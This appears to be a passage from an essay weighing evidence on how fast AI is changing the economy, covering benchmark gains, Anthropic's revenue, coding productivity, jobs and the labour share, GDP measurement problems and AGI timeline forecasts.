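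AI has improved even faster at mathematics. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the set between those dates, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable.

Revenue has also grown fast, from almost nothing. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 13 times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $44 billion a year, or less than 0.04 percent of world output. If revenue grew 13-fold in each of the next two years, it would reach about 6 percent of today's world output. Growth that fast probably can't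 last, but today's small share is poor evidence that revenue will remain a small part of the economy.

Some of this revenue is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, probably including rivals who trained their own models on answers from Anthropic's models. Much of the rest goes to suppliers of computing power. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which makes the company's finances look worse than they are. The loss includes a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion, which Anthropic took in 2026 because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable.

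Investors are betting on much more growth. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware.

So far, AI development looks more like the world Christiano described. The best systems have come from large, well-funded companies, not from a small team with an odd prototype. But Yudkowsky never ruled out large AI revenues, and he expected existing trends to continue for a while. Both men would have predicted a fast, steady rise in ability for most of these years.

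### Why much more code brings only a little more software

If AI makes people much more productive, companies should produce much more. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

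A bottleneck could produce these numbers. Suppose coding used to take 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and approval take as long as before. A release then takes about 77 percent of the time it used to, so a team can make 30 percent more of them. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only 56 percent more. Programmers might also be writing more code for each release because code now takes less effort to write. And people who already have enough apps won't download more because more exist.

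Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. In the third quarter of 2026, its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Its revenue per employee rose less than fivefold, to $6.6 million over the latest 12 months from $1.4 million the year before. The periods differ, and revenue depends on many things besides code, but the increase in code does not mean the company produces 45 times as much.

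In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell gives another reason why progress on one task may not raise output. Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, had described to him a job with two parts, writing him an email about an idea and then discussing it with him on a call. AI could write the email faster than she could, but it couldn't take the call. She would have to learn the AI's choice of words before she could discuss them, so it was quicker to write the email herself.

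Someone who rated the two tasks separately might predict that AI would double her productivity, when it would change nothing. Once AI could also take the call, it could do the whole job. Trammell concludes that the effects of automation may come later and more suddenly than models based on separate tasks predict. If he is right, small effects today are weaker evidence for slow change than they seem.

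### What businesses report

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). That is quick for a business technology, but AI itself has improved much faster.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

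Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this delay between using a technology and reorganising around it. But profits are an imperfect sign of how useful AI is. If all accounting firms use AI to halve their costs and competition then forces them to halve their prices, customers get most of the benefit and no firm reports much extra profit. Companies may also pay for new systems now and gain from them later.

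### Jobs and the labour share

AI hasn't caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, a tiny number for an economy that size.

Young people in jobs that AI can do may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19 percent below that of their peers. This fits Catalini and colleagues' warning that firms might automate the routine work that beginners learn from, though other changes in the same industries could account for part of the gap. A drop in entry-level hiring can also take years to show up in national totals.

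The labour share has fallen further than one might expect from the unemployment figures. Workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). By a broader measure, wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all income in the economy. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

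The explosive growth and gradual displacement views both predict a falling labour share, while the simplest bottleneck formula predicts a rising one. The share has fallen from about 58 percent in 1970, but this counts only slightly against the formula because the long decline has coincided with weaker unions, globalisation and the growth of dominant companies. AI may have added to the decline recently, but we would need to separate its effect from those older causes before using the figure to support any of the views.

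### Growth and productivity

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That rate is fast for a rich country but far from explosive, since output would take about 16 years to double.

We also can't infer much about the trend from one quarter. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2 percent in the fourth.

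Brown connects the latest strength partly to spending on AI. But building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI it runs never does anything useful, so a construction boom could come before either a boom in what AI produces or a crash. Spending figures can also overstate AI's effect on American output. If a company imports $10 billion of servers, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP.

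AI's effect on how people work is more likely to show up in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, with output up 3.7 percent and hours almost unchanged. Over the whole year it grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT, and growth in the latest year was no higher than that period's average.

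The Tribune's figures came out before the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP, so productivity growth may turn out to be somewhat higher. But only a very large revision would distinguish between the four views.

### What GDP can miss

That revision shows how much growth figures depend on measurement. The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4 percent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the government had changed its estimates of software prices.

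Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose businesses spend $110 on software this year, up from $100 last year. Their real purchases grew by about 5 percent if the index rose 5 percent, but by about 16 percent if it fell 5 percent. The businesses bought the same software in both cases, but the statisticians judged differently how much better or cheaper it had become.

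Trammell says in the Epoch AI interview that real GDP "is not a quantity", because no single number can measure the total amount of an economy's many different goods. For example, an economy might at first make 100 loaves at $1 each and one computer at $100, and later make 100 loaves and ten computers, with computers now also costing $1 each. Its output has risen more than fivefold at the old prices, from $200 to $1,100, but only 9 percent at the new prices, from $101 to $110.

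Both calculations are correct. Statisticians average the two, which here gives growth of about 145 percent, and update the prices often. That works well when prices change a little each year. But if AI made some goods a hundred times cheaper within a few years, reasonable methods could give different answers about whether growth was explosive.

New goods are even harder to measure, since they have no old price. Trammell imagines a Mongol empire in which people can consume only horses. Going from five horses to ten doubles their real consumption, which can grow without limit as they get more horses. Yet many people would rather live like a middle-class American than own any number of horses. A measure of consumption that doubles when the number of horses doubles can't also reflect that preference. Similarly, real GDP could rise a thousandfold because machines made more of what we already have,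 or rise much less while they invented things we would value far more.

AI that a company uses only for its own research barely shows up in GDP. Nobody buys that research, so national accountants usually value it at what it cost to produce. If a laboratory uses $1 billion of computing to do research that would have cost $20 billion in salaries, they record about $1 billion. AI already does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, and if that research set off an intelligence explosion, the company might appear in the statistics mainly as a large buyer of chips and electricity.

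These problems are a reason to watch other measures as well, but they don't mean that AI has already transformed the economy unnoticed. If AI were doing most of the work in ordinary businesses, we would expect to see it in employment and company accounts, however badly statisticians measured output.

### Forecasts of AGI and of growth

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

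| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists, 2023 | unaided machines outperform people at all mental and physical tasks | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | the same | 2047, on the same condition |
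| Metaculus, April 2026 | someone launches the first "general AI system" | 2032 |

The first and last rows come from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. The middle two come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where "top professional" means someone better than 90 percent of people in the occupation. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

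The forecasts in the middle rows are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's experts gave a median 80 percent chance of that happening. Because 2050 is the median date if it does, their forecasts imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of the 80 percent.

Definitions don't explain all of the differences between forecasts. The computer scientists' median date in 2023 was earlier than that of the institute's experts, even though only the computer scientists had to allow time for physical work, and humanoid robots are still rare. Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. The Metaculus date was 2062 in 2020, and it moved 30 years earlier in about six years. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

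Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project rely more on trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimate that time horizons are doubling every four to four and a half months. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 that doubled every four months would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would reach a working year in spring 2030.

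Those dates are far earlier than 2050, but they aren't dates for AGI. An AI that completed half of a set of clearly defined, year-long software projects might still be a poor lawyer or head teacher. The trend might also break, and METR can't yet measure horizons that long. But anyone who expects AGI around 2050 should be able to explain either why the trend will slow down or what AI will still lack once it can do a year's work on its own.

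Forecasts of economic growth differ for a similar reason. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the low estimates consider only what recent models such as GPT-4 can do, while the high ones assume that AGI will arrive and improve itself. These different assumptions can't fully explain the gap, though, because the experts Cunningham cites expected only a small boost to growth even if very capable AI arrived by 2030.

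A single growth forecast can also hide what a person believes. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive by 2040 and make output grow 20 percent a year, and otherwise expects growth of 2 percent. Her median forecast for 2040 is 2 percent and her average is 3.8 percent. Readers could mistake the median for a prediction that AI won't matter, or the average for a prediction of a moderate boom, which she doesn't expect with or without AGI. It would be more useful to ask her how likely AGI is and how fast output would grow in each case.
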